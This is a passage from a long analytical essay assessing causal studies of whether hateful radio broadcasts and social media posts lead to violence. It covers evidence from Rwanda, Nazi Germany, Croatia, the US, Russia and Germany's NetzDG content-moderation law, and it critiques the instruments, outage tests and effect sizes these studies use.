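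Yanagizawa-Drott also suggests that the station caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths. The estimate assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. The assumption is doubtful for militia members, who had better weapons and probably each killed more people.

### Who was listening

Danning's main objection is that nobody measured listening in Rwanda, and coverage is a poor substitute for it. According to the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, yet only about 20% of people lived where the software predicted a signal. Research in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars, markets and minibuses. Some evidence suggests that Rwandans had the same habits, and much of the country's farmland lies on slopes with better reception than the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening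 to the radio, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard.

These habits would usually make the estimate too small. If many people in villages with poor coverage heard RTLM anyway, the villages differed less in listening than in coverage, so a modest difference in violence would reflect a larger effect per hour of listening. The roof story is also an example of spillover. Group listening alone cannot explain why villages with a better signal had more prosecutions.

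The errors would be a more serious problem if they depended on the terrain. In the decades before the genocide, a government programme had encouraged rural households to move to hillsides or valley bottoms. If their choice depended on the same slopes that the software uses to predict reception, the coverage estimates could be systematically wrong, and the bias could go in either direction. Danning raises this as a possibility but has no data on how often it happened.

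He also tested whether RTLM coverage helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to rank the rest, repeating this for 100 random divisions of the data. The model ranked the village with more participants higher in 64.4% of pairs, and in 64.5% when he left out RTLM coverage.

Danning takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the coverage measure. But an increase of 12% per standard deviation is small compared with the differences between villages, so a real effect of that size might barely improve the predictions. The test does show that a map of RTLM's signal would have done little to help forecast where participation would be highest. Danning also wrote a summary for FIRE, the free-speech group that employed him. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence* concludes that reception is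 unlikely to have caused violence. His article is more careful and accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect.

Danning also cites an analysis by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who used the same coverage data to compare whole communes and found no significant association between coverage and killing. Comparing communes loses the main strength of the original design and makes the radio look less harmful than it was, because RTLM's coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and where rebel troops advanced early and stopped the killing.

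### Timing and the perpetrators' accounts

Before Yanagizawa-Drott's study, the political scientist Scott Straus made the main quantitative challenge to the popular image of "radio machete". His article *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) rejected the view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide and found more limited effects that depended on context. A condensed version, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, sets out the evidence on reach, timing, content and the perpetrators' own accounts.

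The genocide took place almost everywhere in Rwanda, but RTLM's signal did not reach the whole country. Violence also began on different dates in different regions. Straus tried four guesses at the station's range, and none matched the pattern of early and late outbreaks well. One guess assumed that reception was poor in the mountains, which made the early violence in the north-west look like evidence against an effect of the radio. But in Yanagizawa-Drott's data, the more powerful transmitter was on a mountain in that region.

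The transmitter data are open to question. Rwanda's broadcasting agency told Yanagizawa-Drott that the Mount Muhe transmitter had a power of 1,000 watts and the one in Kigali, the capital, had 100 watts. But a radio technician had told the international tribunal for Rwanda that the Muhe transmitter was the weaker one. If he was right, the study overstates coverage in the north-west.

Most of the killing happened in April, but the most extreme broadcasts seem to have come from mid-May onwards, so Straus infers that the broadcasts cannot have driven most of the violence. However, only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed come from the first month of the genocide. He also deliberately left out the nine months that RTLM had been on the air before the genocide began. Yanagizawa-Drott's village comparison includes the effect of everything people heard from July 1993, but his data have no dates,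 so they can't show whether attacks followed particular broadcasts. The tribunal listed about ten cases, mainly around Kigali, in which RTLM named people or places that killers then attacked.

In 2002, Straus surveyed 210 randomly chosen prisoners who had confessed to taking part in the Rwandan genocide and been sentenced. Of the 176 who answered the question, about 85% said that radio had not led them to join the attacks. None named it as the most important reason. Most had joined after a local official, a prominent neighbour or a group of violent young men recruited them in person.

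These interviews are compatible with the claim that RTLM caused 10% of the participation, though people often cite them against it. About 15% of the prisoners said that radio led them to take part. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that direct effects account for about 35,000 people, or 7% of those prosecuted, and that the other 16,000 joined militia violence because of radio reception in nearby villages. Someone whose neighbour recruited him would have no reason to mention the radio. Prisoners may also have had reasons to blame the authorities, so neither figure is exact.

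The prisoners who said that radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others and were more often leaders. Straus notes that they may have tuned in because they already hated Tutsis. The terrain comparison largely avoids this problem, since residents' attitudes do not affect whether hills block the signal. But it gives an average for villages and cannot show which residents responded. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that RTLM influenced a minority of people, some of whom then drew in others.

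### German radio under two governments

Danning notes that changes over time often measure exposure more accurately than differences between places, because people can walk to a place with better reception. German radio between the wars offers both kinds of variation. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) follows the same network through two changes in its political content.

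Until 1929 German radio avoided politics. The Weimar Republic's democratic governments then began to use it for their own messages and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took control of the radio, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so Adena and colleagues also used distance from the transmitters, controlling for population, nearby cities and earlier voting. Distance is less convincingly random than terrain, but the change in broadcast content makes up for much of this weakness. In areas with a stronger signal, the Nazi vote grew more slowly up to 1930 and faster in early 1933, and a fixed difference between districts is unlikely to explain both. The signal was also unrelated to the Nazi vote in 1928, before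 political broadcasting began.

"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. Figures for radio subscriptions confirmed that a stronger signal brought more listeners. Yanagizawa-Drott had no such check for Rwanda. If four voters listened for each subscription, the persuasion rate was 36.8% for the anti-extremist broadcasts of 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi campaign of 1933.

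Adena and colleagues also studied behaviour closer to violence. Between 1929 and 1932, German cities with a stronger radio signal did not differ significantly from other cities in the number of anti-Jewish acts, most of which were harassment. In 1933 and 1934, cities with a stronger signal had more anti-Jewish acts. For the later 1930s, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 21% more deportations of Jews and 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The results for the later 1930s depend more on the controls because they compare cities during a period when the radio's slant no longer changed.

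The deportation figures are a proxy for local hostility because, before 1942, most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a non-Jewish neighbour. A denunciation could lead to a person's death, but the state carried out the violence. Radio had no significant effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, the only outcome in the later period that directly measures physical destruction. Party officials organised those attacks, which may be why the local audience made little difference.

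The effect of Nazi radio on deportations and letters varied with a city's history of antisemitism, and in some cities it was reversed. Adena and colleagues divided cities that had Jewish communities in the fourteenth century by whether residents had carried out pogroms during the Black Death, a sign of long-standing local antisemitism. In cities with medieval pogroms, the effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities without them, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

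Adena and colleagues use this reversal to separate persuasion from coordination. Broadcasts that only told antisemites they could act without punishment might have had no effect in a tolerant city, but they should not have reduced denunciations there. So at least part of the effect must have come from listeners changing their minds, in some places against the Nazis. A pogrom in 1349 is a distant measure of opinion in 1937, but radio also had larger effects where an extreme nationalist party had done well in elections in 1924.

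### Serbian radio, Father Coughlin and appeals to rebels

A hostile broadcast can also affect people it was not meant for. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) studied Croatian villages near the border with Serbia, where the two sides had fought from 1991 to 1995. Serbian public radio, which still had a nationalist slant, reached some of these villages by accident. The researchers tested reception with an ordinary radio in 139 villages and predicted it from transmitters and terrain in 417.

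In a survey, 78% of respondents who said they could receive Serbian radio listened at least occasionally, and anecdotal evidence suggests that many tuned in for old Yugoslav singers. Villages with good reception of Serbian radio gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalist parties in 2007 and were more likely to have anti-Serbian graffiti in the centre. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect, and neither did reception of two popular Croatian stations.

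In a separate experiment, 80 ethnic Croatian students listened to one of three mixes: Croatian radio alone, or Croatian radio with either Serbian public radio or a more neutral Serbian private station. Both mixes with Serbian radio increased hostility towards Serbs, and the one with public radio increased it more. Attitudes towards Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. The experiment supports the village results, but neither study measured violence. The estimated persuasion rate of 3–4% is for votes, and the listeners moved away from the broadcasters' side.

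In the United States in the 1930s, the Catholic priest Charles Coughlin reached 30 million radio listeners a week with a programme that combined populism, antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) used terrain and other geographical features that affected the signal to estimate the programme's effect, and found that exposure reduced Franklin Roosevelt's share of the vote in the 1936 presidential election. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered his share by about two percentage points, according to *Tianyi Wang*, a ScienceNews profile of the economist.

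On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with about 11% for Fox News in earlier research. The effects were larger among Catholics and lasted after he left the air. More exposed places were also more likely to form a local branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Founding a branch takes more commitment than voting but, as with the Klan, is still very different from attacking someone.

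Radio can also reduce violence. In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes studied broadcasts that urged fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to leave. To estimate the broadcasts' effect, they used differences in reception caused by terrain and changes in broadcasting over time. More messages led to more defections, fewer deaths and fewer attacks on civilians. Unlike the Croatian and American studies, theirs measured violence itself. Its audience also included armed men who could stop killing by leaving, so persuading one of them might prevent many attacks.

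### Prior hostility and state backing

The German results are the clearest evidence that a broadcast's effect depends on what its audience already believes. The evidence from Rwanda is less direct. The effect of full radio coverage was about half as large where the rate of primary schooling among Hutu household heads was one standard deviation (six percentage points) higher. Educated people may have been better at judging propaganda, or they may have had access to newspapers with other views. Rwandan schools had taught ethnic stereotypes, so education could easily have increased the effect instead.

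RTLM's effect was also weaker where Tutsis made up a larger share of the population, but only for individual violence. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that civilians may have seen attacks on a larger minority as more dangerous. If so, whether listeners joined the violence depended on the risk they expected to face as well as on what they thought of Tutsis.

The influence of RTLM's message is hard to separate from that of the state. RTLM told people that the government wanted the killing and would not protect the victims. Its presenters treated Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy, and soldiers and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man who joined the attacks after listening to RTLM might have done so because it had made him hate his neighbours, or because it had told him, correctly, who held power and what might happen to him if he refused. Prisoners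 who told Straus that radio had incited them often described it as a source of instructions from the authorities.

The German evidence cannot separate the effect of radio content from that of government support, because both changed in January 1933. Coughlin had an enormous audience and campaigned against the president in office, but Wang's main outcome was votes, so the study cannot show how official support would have changed the programme's effect on violence. To distinguish the two influences, researchers would need to compare places that heard the same hateful broadcast under authorities who differed in their willingness to punish attacks. None of these studies makes that comparison. Until one does, the Rwandan estimate, which comes from propaganda that a government backed with force, is a poor guide to the effect of similar words where the police would arrest anyone who acted on them.

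## Social media and hate crimes

Studies of social media in Germany and the United States come closer than studies of radio in Rwanda to showing what hostile messages do without the state's backing. Rwandan listeners knew that their government wanted the killing, whereas the police in Germany in 2015, and in the United States when Donald Trump launched his presidential campaign that year, could arrest anyone who attacked a refugee or a Muslim. However, Trump was president for part of the American study.

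People could open Facebook almost anywhere, so researchers could not study its effects by comparing places where hills did and didn't block access. They instead used outages, which cut people off for hours or days and can reveal quick effects. They also used chance events in a platform's early history that gave some places more users for years afterwards. These differences in early adoption can reveal slow effects.

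### Anti-refugee posts and attacks in Germany

In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) asked whether hostility on Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany, where about a million had arrived in 2015 and 2016. Two refugee-support and anti-racism groups, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two thirds were cases of damage to refugee homes. The rest were 534 assaults, 225 arson attacks, 339 incidents at demonstrations and 11 suspected cases. Assault and arson together made up less than a quarter of the incidents.

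Müller and Schwarz measured online hostility using the Facebook page of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), an anti-immigration party with more followers than any other German party. Visitors could post on the page directly, and the party set no rules against racist comments. The researchers counted the posts each week that contained the German word for refugee. The weekly count averaged 84 and ranged from 2 to 259. To measure local exposure, they found the home towns of 39,632 people who had been active on the page.

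In their May 2019 draft, Müller and Schwarz combined the two measures in a model covering 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks:

attacks = β(users × posts) + γ(local characteristics × posts) + week effect + municipality effect + error

Here "attacks" is the number of incidents per 10,000 asylum seekers in one municipality in one week. "Users" is the number of people active on the AfD page per 10,000 residents, and "posts" is the national number of refugee posts that week, divided by 10,000. The municipality effect removes permanent differences between municipalities, such as a long-established neo-Nazi scene. The week effect removes anything that raised attacks equally across the country. This is a form of difference-in-differences, in which β shows whether, when posting surged, attacks rose more in towns with many users than in towns with few.

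The estimate of β was 0.369. Bochum and Hanover differ by about 2.86 users per 10,000 residents, and a busy week had about 123 more refugee posts than a quiet one, or 0.0123 in units of 10,000 posts. Multiplying 0.369 by 2.86 and by 0.0123 gives 0.013 extra attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers, which is about 35% of the average of 0.038. The increase came from property damage, arson and assault, with no clear effect on incidents at demonstrations.

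### The news and the Nutella page

A news event could produce this pattern even if Facebook had no effect. Suppose a report of a crime by a refugee leads people to post more and some of them to attack refugees. The week effect removes the national rise in attacks, but β will still be positive if the report causes more anger in towns where the far right is strong.

Müller and Schwarz therefore allowed the effect of posting to vary with 29 local characteristics, including the AfD's share of the vote, past neo-Nazi murders, newspaper sales and broadband access. This lowered β from 0.369 to 0.285, which was still statistically significant. The AfD's vote share did not predict a larger rise in attacks once the model included Facebook users. But someone who comments on a party's page is probably more committed than someone who only votes for it, so these controls may not fully capture local hostility.

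A better check is to measure Facebook use among people with no connection to the far right. No town-level figures on Facebook use existed, so Müller and Schwarz located 21,915 people who had been active on the German page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. Critics doubted that a single fan page could support such a large claim. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that "there will never be a perfect Facebook usage measure" and that activity on the Nutella page was unrelated to far-right activity. The measure is crude, with an average of about five located users per municipality, but random errors from such small numbers would usually hide a relationship rather than create one. The Nutella measure also gave similar results.

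Other tests in the 2019 draft do less to rule out news as the explanation. Posts about Muslims, Jews or the European Union had no significant relationship with attacks on refugees, which suggests that general anger on the page was not responsible. But news about refugees would produce the same result, since it would increase posts about refugees and not posts about the European Union. The relationship was also weaker in weeks when Brexit, Trump's election or the European football championship held the public's attention. Those events reduced coverage of refugees on television and in newspapers as well as posts about them on Facebook, so this test cannot isolate Facebook's role.

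### When Facebook went down

Outages provide the strongest test, because a server fault does not change the news or a town's politics. Müller and Schwarz used eight major Facebook outages across Germany and 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems during a week, counting only faults that lasted at least 24 hours. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the study's overall totals.

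| | Local internet outages | Facebook outages |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 313 municipality-weeks | 8 |
| Area affected | single municipalities | all of Germany |
| Change in attacks | about 70% fewer | about 40% fewer |
| Attacks expected at the average rate | about 2 | about 240 |

During internet outages, local people wrote significantly fewer posts and comments on the AfD page, so they did not simply switch to their phones. National posting about refugees continued as usual, but attacks rose with the number of those posts only in municipalities with a working connection.

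The drop in attacks during internet outages is hard to explain by people posting about violence that had already happened. If attacks caused the posts, an outage would reduce posts but leave attacks unchanged. If time online kept people from committing attacks, an outage would increase attacks. But an internet outage also cuts off news sites, games and other social networks, and losing these could also explain the drop. Müller and Schwarz found no sign that outages had larger effects where broadband was more common, which is some evidence against this. Facebook's own outages are a cleaner test because the rest of the internet kept working.

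The small number of attacks is a bigger problem for the analysis of internet outages. On average, there was one attack for every 149 municipality-weeks, so the 313 municipality-weeks with outages would normally contain about two. Even if outages had no effect, there would be no attacks in those weeks about one time in eight. A broader definition of internet problems, covering more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, gave similar results, but even those would normally contain only about eight attacks. The 70% figure therefore depends on a difference of only a few attacks.

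The main internet-outage estimate is also suspiciously large, at more than five times the size of the relationship it should cancel. Complete loss of Facebook should reduce β to zero, but this estimate makes it strongly negative, which would imply that AfD users protected against attacks during an outage. Müller and Schwarz attribute the large effect to outages cutting people off completely. With so few attacks, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

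The data include many attacks but only eight Facebook outages. Each outage affected every municipality at once, so the 40% figure only compares outage weeks with other weeks, and the outage weeks may have had fewer attacks for unrelated reasons. A 40% fall is also large given that outages usually last hours, while the data count the whole week as affected.

Müller and Schwarz avoided part of this problem by testing whether the outages weakened the link between posts and attacks in towns with many AfD users. They repeated the analysis with 500 sets of randomly chosen weeks. About 5% of the random sets gave a result at least as strong as the real one, compared with about 3% for internet outages. The results are unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

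### How the claim changed between drafts

The wording of the conclusion changed several times. In an early abstract of *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz wrote only that the effect "decreases with internet outages". By May 2018, they had written that internet and Facebook outages "fully undo the correlation between social media and hate crime", and they kept that phrase in the 2019 draft. In an August 2018 story quoted by the Social Science Research Council, the New York Times called the work a "landmark study that claims to prove" that Facebook makes communities more prone to racial violence.

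By June 2020, Müller and Schwarz had removed the phrase from their abstract. In that month's abstract and the one published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021, they wrote that social media "can act as a propagation mechanism for violent crimes" and no longer stated how much of the correlation the outages removed.

The estimates in the 2019 draft support the more careful wording. With the basic controls, β was 0.398 in ordinary weeks, and a Facebook outage lowered it by 0.327, or about four fifths. The margin of error for that reduction runs from slightly below zero to about 0.69, so the data are compatible with outages having no effect on the correlation, removing it or reversing it. With all the controls, the margin of error just excludes zero. Even in 2019, Müller and Schwarz named local xenophobia as one of the deeper sources of hatred and did not argue that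 Facebook creates it "out of thin air".

Petrova and colleagues also point out that the German results could reflect a change in the timing of hate crimes rather than their total number. A man who already intends to attack a refugee home may do it in a week when his feed is full of angry posts, and an outage may only delay him. A lasting change in content, such as the one required by Germany's later law on removing illegal posts, is a better test of whether the total number of attacks would fall.

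### Twitter and South by Southwest

Studying longer-lasting differences in social media use avoids the problem of timing, but researchers must then explain why some places have more users. To do this, Müller and Schwarz's *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2022) uses a historical accident, Twitter's promotion of its new service in March 2007 at South by Southwest, a festival and technology conference in Austin, Texas. The company showed tweets on screens in the hallways and let people join by text message, and the number of tweets per day rose from about 20,000 to 60,000.

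People who joined Twitter at the festival kept using it at home, and their friends joined too. Müller and Schwarz had no attendance lists, so they counted accounts that followed the festival and had joined Twitter in March 2007. These accounts came from 155 American counties, and the number in each county is the instrument for Twitter use in 2015. Because the festival may have attracted people from unusual places, the researchers controlled for the number of festival followers who had joined in 2006. A one-standard-deviation increase in the March 2007 group was associated with 15% more Twitter use in 2015. For the 2006 group, the figure was under 3% and not statistically significant.

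Anti-Muslim hate crimes recorded by the FBI roughly doubled nationally after Trump's campaign began in June 2015. Müller and Schwarz compared each county's average before that date with its average from then until the end of 2017. One standard deviation more Twitter use, equivalent to nearly six times as many users, led to a 32% larger increase in these crimes.

The 32% is also less precise than it sounds. The country recorded fewer than 400 anti-Muslim hate crimes a year across about 3,100 counties, so most counties had none. Since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to each county's average before taking logs. In a county that starts near zero, the 32% therefore describes growth in "incidents plus one". They report similar results with other ways of handling the data.

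The exclusion restriction would fail if the festival's new Twitter users came from counties where anti-Muslim crime was going to rise anyway. Before 2015, hate crimes followed similar trends in counties with and without these early users. The researchers also found no matching effect on hate crimes motivated by race or sexual orientation. Any other cause therefore has to affect anti-Muslim crime in particular and begin at about the time of Trump's campaign.

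Changes in reporting could meet both conditions. If Twitter users publicised attacks on Muslims, victims might have been more willing to go to the police, or officers more likely to record a hate motive. A national survey of crime victims found that victims had become, if anything, slightly less likely to report hate crimes after 2015. But a national figure can't show whether reporting rose in counties with many Twitter users, and Müller and Schwarz had no county data that could settle the question.

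They also studied the effect of Trump's tweets about Muslims, using his golf outings in 2017 as an instrument. On golf days he tweeted about as often as usual, but more of his tweets were about Muslims. Those additional tweets predicted more anti-Muslim hate crimes over the following days, as well as more hostile tweets by his followers and more mentions of Muslims on cable news, especially Fox News. So even if golf affected hate crimes only through the tweets, the estimate would include the effect of the television coverage that followed, which might have influenced people who never opened Twitter.

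### The classmates of VK's founder

VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social network, began in 2006 at Saint Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, was a student. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Early users were mostly Durov's fellow students, who then attracted friends and relatives in their home cities. Petrova and colleagues used the number of students from each city who had studied alongside Durov as an instrument for that city's VK use in 2011. They controlled for the number of students from each city who had attended several years earlier or later, because some cities may always have sent more people to Saint Petersburg.

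The analysis covers 625 cities, excluding Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The SOVA Center, an independent Russian organisation, supplied records of murders, beatings and death threats between 2007 and 2015. To measure earlier hostility, the researchers used each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, a nationalist party that won 9.2% nationally. A 10% increase in VK users led to 21.7% more hate crimes in the city with the most Rodina support, but had close to zero effect in the city with the least.

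In an earlier abstract, Petrova and colleagues wrote that VK increased ethnic hate crimes "only in cities" that were already strongly nationalist. In the 2024 revision, they report no consistent effect for the average city, though the margins of error do not rule out large effects.

The study's main weakness is its instrument. When an instrument only weakly predicts exposure, small flaws in it can badly distort the result. Econometricians measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, and the version best suited to this study was 16, below the recommended threshold of 23. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report margins of error designed for weak instruments.

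Their survey of 4,447 people gives reason to doubt the size of the estimates, though the direction of the effect may be right. Russians may not admit to prejudice, so the researchers asked only how many statements on a list each person agreed with. A random half saw an extra statement about disliking some ethnic groups. The difference between the two halves' average counts implied that about 38% agreed with that statement, compared with 33% when the researchers asked directly. They estimated that a 10% increase in VK users raised agreement by 9.5 percentage points. By the same formula, doubling the number of users would add more than 60 points, which would make almost everyone in a typical city prejudiced.

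Reporting could also distort the crime results if SOVA was more likely to learn of attacks in cities with many VK users. The distortion should be greatest in small towns with little local press, and should increase each year as VK grew. Petrova and colleagues found larger estimates when they excluded small towns, and smaller ones in later years. Neither pattern fits the reporting explanation, although the results without small towns were no longer statistically significant.

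The American study also found that higher Twitter use was associated with more anti-Muslim crime only in counties with a known hate group. Both results fit the pattern for Nazi radio, which had larger effects in cities with a history of antisemitism.

### Refinery faults and the exclusion restriction

Any of these studies could have had a high F-statistic and still violated the exclusion restriction. *Symptom or Culprit* (Du 2023) is an unusually clear example. Du wanted to know whether hostile posts cause crime, and she started with air pollution from American oil refineries.

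Du studied 762 unplanned refinery outages from 2014 to 2019. Such outages often release extra fumes, and levels of volatile organic compounds within 20 kilometres rose by about 7%. People nearby posted 24% more offensive tweets and 30% more racist ones, although they did not tweet more often overall. Crime in these areas rose by 12%, and hate crimes against Black people also increased. Residents could not have predicted the outages, so reverse causality is not a concern.

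If pollution affected crime only by making people more hostile online, dividing one change by the other would give the effect of online hostility:

effect of hostile tweets = change in crime ÷ change in hostile tweets

Dividing a 12% rise in crime by a 30% rise in racist tweets gives an estimate of 0.4, meaning that 1% more racist tweets leads to 0.4% more crime. But if breathing polluted air makes people more aggressive, and this alone would have raised crime by 9%, then only 3 of the 12 percentage points would come from the tweets, and the true effect would be 0.1. If the air accounted for all 12 points, the tweets would have had no effect, even though they rose and fell with crime.

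Du reviews strong evidence that polluted air itself increases aggression. In laboratories, mice and monkeys exposed to it fight more, and studies in London and the United States have linked it to violent crime. Polluted air could therefore cause both racist tweets and assaults, as the title of Du's paper suggests. More data from the same areas would not separate the effect of the tweets from that of the air, because the two change together.

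To solve this problem, Du studied distant counties that the fumes could not reach but whose residents had many online friends near the refineries. On days with pollution spikes, offensive and racist tweets in these counties rose by 1–3% and crimes by 4.5%. The effect disappeared when Du randomly reassigned the outages to other refineries and dates, so it was not due to the connected counties being more aggressive all the time. Crime also rose the next day and did not fall afterwards, which suggests that the spikes did not just shift the timing of crimes that would have happened anyway.

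People far from a refinery are not directly affected by its air, but their online friendships with people near it also reflect family ties, past migration and shared industries. Someone near a refinery who is angry or ill may phone a brother in another state, and that call would follow the same connections as a tweet. Refinery outages can also raise petrol prices, although Du reports that changes in oil markets do not explain her results.

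The relative sizes of the increases are another reason for doubt. Near the refineries, where people breathed the fumes and read the tweets, crime rose less than half as much, in percentage terms, as racist tweets did. In the distant counties, where only the tweets should have mattered, crime rose more than hostile tweets did. The two comparisons are not identical, because residents of the distant counties also read posts from the refinery areas. Even so, tweets alone seem unlikely to account for the whole 4.5%.

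### From a platform to a single attack

The German study estimates how much more attacks increase in towns with heavier Facebook use when hostile posting rises. Like the comparison of villages within a Rwandan commune, it misses any effect that was the same everywhere, so it cannot give a national total. The Twitter and VK studies estimate the effect of having more users over several years, which includes the effects of everything people did on those networks. Du comes closest to isolating hostile content, but her instrument changes thousands of tweets at once and may affect crime in other ways.

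None of these designs changes only what one person reads. A Facebook outage, for example, removes posts about refugees along with party invitations and private messages. Researchers can therefore estimate that some attacks would not have happened without a platform, but they cannot identify which ones.

The New York Times story applied the German study's general finding to one man. It said his isolation in an angry online world, in the small town of Altena, "helped lead him to violence", and offered the study as a sign that this was "more than speculation". If Altena would otherwise have had an average number of attacks, and heavy posting and Facebook use raised that number by the full 35%, about a quarter of its attacks would be due to the increase and the rest would have happened anyway. The data could not show which group this man's attack belonged to, or whether any post he read made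 a difference.

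## Removing or reordering content: laws and platform experiments

To test whether hateful posts, and not just social media in general, lead to attacks, researchers need a change that removes or hides those posts while people keep using the platform. A government can require such a change by law, and a company can make one by revising its rules. In a few experiments, researchers have altered individual users' feeds.

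### Germany's law on hateful posts

In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG. It required social networks with more than two million users in the country to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user reporting them, or face fines of up to €50 million. The law took effect that October, and the fines applied from January 2018.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, examined changes in posts and in attacks on refugees. They collected 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee and scored them with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text "toxic", meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion. Among users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter, toxicity fell by about 19% relative to other users. Among followers of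 the AfD's account, it fell by about 5%. Twitter's archive contains only tweets that had not been deleted, so both figures combine the effect of deletions with any change in what people wrote.

For attacks, the researchers used 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019, of which 7,814 were property damage and 1,693 were assaults. They expected the law to make the most difference in towns where many people had been reading hateful posts, and measured this by the number of people active on the AfD's Facebook page, as Müller and Schwarz had done before. The model is another difference-in-differences:

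asinh(attacks) = θ(AfD users × after) + γ(local characteristics × after) + municipality effect + quarter effect + error

Here "attacks" is the number of incidents in a municipality in one quarter, and "after" is 1 from October 2017 and 0 before. The function asinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, resembles a logarithm for large numbers but is defined at zero. "AfD users" is the number of these users per resident, measured in standard deviations.

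The main estimate of θ was −0.009, which Jiménez Durán and colleagues describe as a 1% fall in anti-refugee incidents for each standard deviation of exposure. They treat the outcome as a logarithm, although most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. Going from no incidents to one raises asinh by 0.88. If most of the change came from municipalities with few or no incidents, a fall of 0.009 would mean about one fewer incident per 100 municipalities each quarter. The average was 14 per 100, so the proportional fall would be closer to 7%.

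Jiménez Durán and colleagues considered a 1% fall in attacks plausible partly because the tweets of AfD followers had become only 5% less toxic. A 7% fall is harder to explain by such a small change, unless the posts that disappeared were the ones most likely to lead to attacks.

### Other explanations for the fall

The estimate assumes that without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in towns with many AfD users as in towns with few. The trends did match in the seven quarters before the law took effect. But attacks had peaked in early 2016, and they might have fallen most in the most hostile places even without the law. This explanation is less likely because refugee arrivals had slowed more than a year before the law, and leaving out the peak months did not change the result.

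Comparing towns by their number of AfD voters is a more useful check. After October 2017, attacks rose in towns with more AfD voters relative to other towns, but fell in towns with more AfD Facebook users. Any explanation other than the law would have to account for both changes. One is still possible. The AfD entered the national parliament for the first time in September 2017, and its most active supporters, who are more likely than ordinary voters to comment on its Facebook page, may have turned to conventional politics just as the law took effect.

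Jiménez Durán and colleagues also estimated the law's effect on the whole country by comparing Germany with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of 21 other countries. They chose the weights so that the average's hate crime rate closely tracked Germany's before the law. In 2018–2020, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than this average. Homicides, which the law should not have affected, showed no clear change.

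The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law, and report a p-value of 0.045. That is the smallest value the test can produce with 22 countries (1/22), so Germany's fall was the most unusual of the group. But the test still compares one country with 21 others that record hate crimes in different ways. Lithuania made up 55% of the average, although the result was similar without it.

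### Fewer attacks, the same attitudes

If hateful posts lead to attacks by making people dislike refugees, removing the posts should improve attitudes. Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested this with a German survey that asked the same people in 2016 and 2018 whether refugees were good for the economy, the culture and their neighbourhood. Attitudes did not improve more among people who used social media at least once a week than among other people. On an index from 0 to 100, the margin of error excludes an improvement of more than about half a point. For AfD supporters, a much smaller group, it excludes an improvement of more than about three points.

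Deleting posts could reduce attacks even if it doesn't change anyone's attitudes. In a hypothetical town, five men want to set fire to a refugee home, but none will do it alone. If they see one another's posts, they may act together. If the platform deletes the posts first, there may be no fire, even though all five would give the same survey answers as before.

An experiment that leaves attitudes unchanged does not rule out an effect on violence. A change in attitudes does not establish such an effect either, because a message might make thousands of people slightly more hostile without helping any of them find an accomplice.

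The direct evidence for coordination in Germany is weak. Jiménez Durán and colleagues could establish the number of perpetrators for only 9% of incidents. In that subset, the fall in attacks by several people was twice as large as the fall in attacks by one person. But group attacks were also more common in the subset, so the proportional fall may have been no larger. Toxic users' tweets also became less threatening, which is consistent with the coordination explanation but also with a fear of prosecution.

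The survey covered opinions about refugees in general and did not ask whether violence against them was acceptable. It also could not detect a change among the very few people who might commit an attack, so some potential attackers may have changed their minds even though the attitudes of social media users as a whole did not improve.

Müller and Schwarz (2025) argue in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that the law disrupted the channels that turn hatred into violence. They also suggest that generative language models could "soften" hateful posts, which would distort debate less than deleting them. Softening might achieve less if the law worked mainly by preventing coordination, because a politely worded post can still show readers that someone nearby agrees with them.

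### A random feed in India

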